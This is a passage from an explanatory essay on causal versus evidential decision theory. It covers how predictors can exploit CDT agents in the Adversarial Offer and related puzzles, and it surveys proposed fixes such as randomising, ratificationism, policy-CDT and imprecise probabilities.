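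Some learners can't settle on an even split either. An "epsilon-greedy" learner takes whichever act currently looks best, apart from random experiments that become rarer over time. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner can keep taking several acts in fixed proportions only if each would be equally good when taken all the time. Always saying a number earns −1 and always leaving earns 0, so the learner can't keep mixing the two. Another of their theorems rules out saying only numbers, provided the learner keeps experimenting in an ordinary way, because leaving would look better whichever number it was saying. So if the proportions settle at all, the learner must leave in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

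The learner never settles on leaving for good, though. When it mostly leaves, Omega predicts "leave", so a random experiment with "zero" wins 3 and makes "zero" look good. If the learner averages its past rewards, it then says "zero" until about three losses have cancelled out the win, and goes back to leaving. These lapses become rarer as its experiments do.

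## Can someone profit from this, and can the theory be changed to prevent it?

Nobody collects the units that Armstrong's player loses. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a version in which someone does. In their Adversarial Offer, two boxes, B1 and B2, cost $1 each, and a buyer may buy one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer has no source of randomness that she can't predict. His net gains are:

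| | Seller predicts B1 | Seller predicts B2 | Seller predicts neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Buy B2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Oesterheld, commenting on Armstrong's post, called the two problems "structurally essentially the same". A CDT buyer knows that at least one box contains money, so one of them has at least an even chance of containing $3. He values that box at 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 or more, and buys it. But whichever box he buys is empty three times out of four, so his average return is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, a loss that goes to the seller. An EDT buyer expects this loss from buying either box, so he buys neither.

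The seller could predict the buyer by ordinary means. In an online discussion of the paper, Oesterheld suggested that the buyer could be a computer program and the seller could have a copy of its code. She runs the copy and tosses two coins. She uses the copy's answer unless both coins land tails, in which case she picks one of the other two answers at random, so she is right exactly 75% of the time. Oesterheld granted that a contradiction would follow if the buyer knew its own code and every logical consequence of it, because it would then know which box to avoid. But CDT doesn't assume that the buyer knows all this.

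### Paying to avoid the offer

At 75% accuracy the buyer loses only on average, and the two sides disagree about how to calculate that average. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a Dutch book, a set of offers that an agent would accept individually but that together guarantee it a loss. The seller could try charging a small fee to take the box back, since the buyer regrets the purchase as soon as he has paid. But a buyer who foresees this might not buy a box.

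The Adversarial Offer with Opt-Out solves this by adding an earlier offer. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to sell them if the buyer pays her $0.20. She doesn't try to predict his answer to Monday's offer, and he can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday.

A CDT buyer pays because he applies the seller's 75% accuracy to his future choices but not to the one he is making. On Monday he expects that, if offered the boxes on Tuesday, he will buy one and lose $0.25 on average. He therefore pays $0.20 to avoid the offer, even though he could decline it for free. He doesn't expect to decline it, because on Tuesday he would expect to gain at least $0.50 by buying one of the boxes.

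The fault lies with Tuesday's reasoning. An EDT agent who knew that he would switch to CDT overnight would also pay on Monday.

A causalist can reply that plans often change for good reasons. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines him, a CDT agent would pay to commit to taking one box, but afterwards he takes both. If both boxes are transparent, an EDT agent would also pay to commit to one box, but he takes both once he sees the money. Between the commitment and the choice, though, the CDT agent loses his influence over the prediction, and the EDT agent learns what is in the boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing like this happens between Monday and Tuesday, which makes the buyer's change of mind much harder to defend.

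A reader of Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* proposed another case of this kind. An agent picks box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one (C is followed by A). A perfect predictor has foreseen which box the agent will end up with. That box is empty, the next contains $100, and the one after that contains a bill for $100. If the agent thinks it will keep its first box with probability x, keeping it is worth 100x − 100 and exchanging it is worth 100x − 60. Exchanging is worth $40 more whatever x is, so a CDT agent always pays $60 and ends up with an empty box.

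Schwarz, who was defending a form of CDT, replied that no plan here is ratifiable, so the agent can only stay undecided until something other than a rational choice settles the matter. He said the agent should keep its first box if the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end. If she can, he agreed that the agent has to pay, and he called the case worrying.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more familiar example in the discussion of Oesterheld and Conitzer's paper. Someone offers to play rock-paper-scissors with you. You get $6 if you win and pay $5 if you lose. You know from experience that you win 30% of the time and lose 40% of the time, so you should decline, because you would lose an average of $0.20 per game (0.3 × $6 − 0.4 × $5 = −$0.20).

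A CDT player wouldn't. Suppose he thinks the opponent will play rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. His options are then worth:

- rock: 6s − 5p
- paper: 6r − 5s
- scissors: 6p − 5r

These add up to r + p + s = 1, so the best of them is always worth at least $0.33. (This calculation is not Christiano's.) The opponent only has to guess slightly better than the player, and such opponents exist. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online bot that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

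But the player can easily avoid being exploited by rolling a die to choose his move. He then wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time, and makes about $0.33 per game.

### What if the buyer tosses a coin?

Flipping a coin works in the Adversarial Offer too. If the seller can't predict how it will land, the buyer finds the money half the time or more and gains at least $0.50 on average. One reader, who teaches game theory, couldn't see how to fit a ban on coins into the standard theory.

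CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer the coin. The coin's value is the average of the two boxes' values, so it can't exceed that of the better box. If the boxes are tied, he is indifferent and may choose alphabetically, which the seller can predict. If B1 always contains an extra cent, he may prefer one of the boxes to the coin.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed made this into an argument against CDT in “Dicing with Death”. A traveller in Damascus can pay a small fee to let a coin that Death can't predict decide whether he stays or goes to Aleppo. This cuts his risk of dying from near certainty to a half. But a CDT traveller thinks that one of the cities already gives him at least an even chance of surviving, so he won't pay.

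Leaving the fee aside, Solomon defends indifference between using the coin and choosing a city directly. If Death is waiting in the city that the traveller would otherwise choose, the coin lowers his chance of dying from 1 to 1/2. If Death is in the other city, it raises that chance from 0 to 1/2. If both possibilities are equally likely, the coin is neither better nor worse. But the traveller also believes that Death almost always predicts people correctly, and given that belief, the first possibility is much more likely than the second.

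Suppose the buyer tosses a coin whenever the boxes are tied. The seller can respond by watching him and emptying both boxes if he takes out a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose his dollar, so a CDT buyer leaves it in his pocket and is predictable again.

She could also leave both boxes empty whenever she predicts that he will toss a coin, but this is less reliable. A buyer who suspects that they are empty may buy nothing unless she offers a bigger prize. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that both boxes are empty, one of them still has at least a 10% chance of containing the prize, so a prize above $10 is enough to tempt him. She therefore has to know how suspicious he is and predict him well enough to afford the prize.

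Some people in the discussion thought such predictions were unfair. One argued that if a predictor may punish agents for randomising, it may also punish them for following a particular decision theory, and any theory can be made to look bad that way. On this view, a predictor may foresee what the agent does, or draw a limited number of samples from the agent's probabilities, but may not see the probabilities themselves. *How to formalize predictors* supports this with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box unless the probability of two-boxing is exactly 1. The agent wants that probability to be as close to 1 as possible without reaching it, so there is no best choice.

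Daniel Kokotajlo, another participant, replied that people can sometimes tell that someone is about to randomise, and that losing money to such people still seems bad. Oesterheld added that an agent allowed to randomise chooses its probabilities, so predicting them, unlike predicting which theory it used, is predicting its behaviour. But he conceded that if the seller sees only a limited number of samples, some ratifiable set of probabilities always exists, so this way of defeating a causalist who randomises no longer works.

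Oesterheld's distinction seems right for a seller who sees a coin come out of a pocket, but not for exact probabilities, which nobody could observe.

Some buyers can't use a coin effectively. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) considers a seller who predicts the buyer by simulating him. The buyer's best policy is to pick a box at random if he and the simulation can randomise independently, and to buy nothing if they can't. A program can't randomise independently of its simulation if it gets its “random” numbers from a seed that the seller has copied.

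### The buyer who can't make up his mind

The strongest causalist reply is Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), which argues that in some problems a ban on randomising is really a ban on CDT. Neal's example is Ahmed's Newcomb insurance problem, in which a participant first takes one or two boxes and then bets on whether the predictor predicted that choice correctly. If the participant plans to bet that the predictor was wrong, his choice of boxes becomes unstable, because the more he leans towards one box, the better two boxes look, and vice versa.

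Neal imagines a display showing "1" or "2" and a button that switches between them. A bell rings when ten minutes remain, but the participant can't tell exactly when time will run out. Whatever the display shows at that moment is his final choice. He keeps pressing the button because each tentative decision makes the other one look better. Eventually he realises that the display is spending about half its time on each number, so his final choice is effectively random. The exact timing of his presses depends on things like an uncomfortable chair or a stray thought about dinner. Predicting his choice with even 80% accuracy would therefore require a detailed simulation of his thoughts, which is far beyond present technology.

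Neal mentions the Adversarial Offer but leaves open whether his argument extends to it. It seems to extend quite far. A buyer who keeps deliberating goes back and forth between the boxes, as Armstrong's player does between the two numbers. If nobody can predict where he will stop, he gains $0.50 on average. He would also refuse to pay $0.20 on Monday, because he would expect to do well on Tuesday. This reply is better than letting him flip a coin, because he ends up randomising by following CDT and never has to prefer it.

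It doesn't protect every CDT buyer, though. A buyer who calculates once and then buys the better box is predictable, and he has followed CDT as Oesterheld and Conitzer state it. A causalist like Joyce would say he stopped deliberating too soon.

The buyer also has to be nearly perfectly unpredictable, because a seller who is right only 55% of the time can still profit by putting $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. People are mostly predictable when they play rock-paper-scissors, even though they have every reason not to be. Neal's buyer could correct any bias he noticed in himself, but not one that only the seller knew about.

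A computer program is harder still to protect, because the seller can copy all of it, including its indecision. Neal argues, however, that if the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates someone accurately enough, that person can't tell whether he is the real participant or the simulation. If he is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million, so even CDT recommends taking one box.

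The same idea doesn't help in the Adversarial Offer (this step is not in Neal's paper). If the buyer is sure that he and his simulation will both buy nothing, buying looks better to him. If he is the real buyer, both boxes are full and buying one would gain him $2. If he is the simulation, his choice makes no difference, because the real buyer won't buy anything. If he is sure that both of them will take B1, switching to B2 looks better whichever one he is. So he still can't settle on a choice, but now the simulation changes its mind whenever he does, and the box he ends up buying is empty.

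### Does it matter if CDT loses money?

A causalist could say that CDT was never meant for situations like these. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the Adversarial Offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT at its best. Anyone who defends two-boxing will find this answer hard to reject. Oesterheld and Conitzer would also still want a theory that gives good advice to predictable agents, such as computer programs.

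Others may distrust Dutch books in general, but this is awkward for people who accept expected utility theory because of Dutch book arguments. It also doesn't address the original Adversarial Offer, which involves only one decision. Weatherson (2024) makes a more interesting point in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describing a case with several decisions in which EDT predictably does worse than CDT. This is a good reason not to judge theories by their winnings alone, but Oesterheld and Conitzer's objection is specifically about voluntary losses.

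In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, made a similar argument that doesn't need a seller who fills boxes. He argued that a bookmaker can profit whenever an agent's causal and evidential expectations differ for an act it might perform, because the agent will value the same bet differently while deciding than before or afterwards. He concluded that the two expectations should be equal, and so that causality has to include logical correlations such as the one between an agent and an accurate model of it.

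Ahmed's “Betting on the Past”, quoted in *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, offers two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false, while Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 pays $9 more either way, so a CDT agent takes it. But the proposition is false for anyone who takes Bet 1, so they lose $1. In a deterministic world, it is true for anyone who takes Bet 2, so they win $1.

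Causalists have written more about this last kind of case than about the Adversarial Offer, and none of the work described here stops the seller from making money. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, answers a related dilemma by the philosopher Adam Elga, who argued that CDT can't give the right answer in both a bet on the laws of nature and a Newcomb problem based on the same laws. She replies that an agent's beliefs shift as it deliberates, so it need not bring the same beliefs to both problems. Sandgren and Williamson instead proposed a modified theory, Selective CDT. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Selective CDT still recommends two-boxing in every Newcomb problem.

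### Changing the theory

**Ratificationism** requires agents to choose only ratifiable acts. In the Adversarial Offer, as in Armstrong's game, no act is ratifiable unless the buyer can randomise. If he has an unpredictable coin, the only ratifiable option is to take each box half the time, which makes money. Ratificationism therefore gives him a reason to toss the coin, which ordinary CDT didn't. But if the seller leaves the boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, nothing is ratifiable again. If the buyer is sure he will toss the coin, he would rather buy nothing, but if he is sure he will buy nothing, he would rather buy a box.

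Under **policy-CDT**, the buyer follows the plan he would have committed himself to at the start. In the Opt-Out version, declining both offers costs nothing and opting out costs $0.20, so he never opts out and avoids the sure loss. Policy-CDT doesn't help when there is only one decision, so he still buys a box in the original Adversarial Offer.

It also lets trivial events change what an agent should do. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is examined by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. On one reading of policy-CDT, he should take one box, because on Thursday he could still have influenced the prediction. If he had had no decision to make on Thursday, he should take both. They also ask what happens if the buyer's wife, who shares his bank account and his beliefs, makes Monday's decision for him. It isn't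 clear whose plan he should then follow.

Solomon's risk-averse version of CDT makes the buyer harder to exploit, but a good enough predictor can still profit from him. Solomon doesn't apply the theory to this problem himself. If the buyer squares the probability of winning, a box with an even chance of containing $3 is worth −1 + 3 × (1/2)² = −$0.25 to him, so he declines. When the boxes look equally good to him, the seller has to put in more than $4 to tempt him, and at 75% accuracy she would lose money on that offer. At 90% accuracy she can put in $5. He then values buying a box at $0.25 but loses $0.50 on average.

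**Imprecise probabilities** are the most promising of the changes that Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss. The buyer considers several sets of probabilities instead of one, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across them. If B1 is 75% likely to be empty on one set and B2 is 75% likely to be empty on another, each box is worth −$0.25 at worst, so he buys neither. He still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more on every set. Some philosophers hold that a rational agent must accept at least one of two complementary bets. The buyer breaks this rule when he refuses both boxes, but Seamus Bradley has argued that it shouldn't apply to agents with imprecise probabilities.

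This buyer would also have a reason to toss an unpredictable coin, since it gives him at least an even chance of finding money under every set of probabilities. But he is safe only if he considers a wide enough range. If he thinks each box has between a 40% and a 60% chance of containing money, each is worth at least 0.4 × $3 − $1 = $0.20, so he buys one and loses. The range has to reflect how well the seller predicts him, and the rule of preparing for the worst doesn't include a way to set it. If he always uses a wide range to be safe, he will also turn down good bets from people who aren't predicting him at all.
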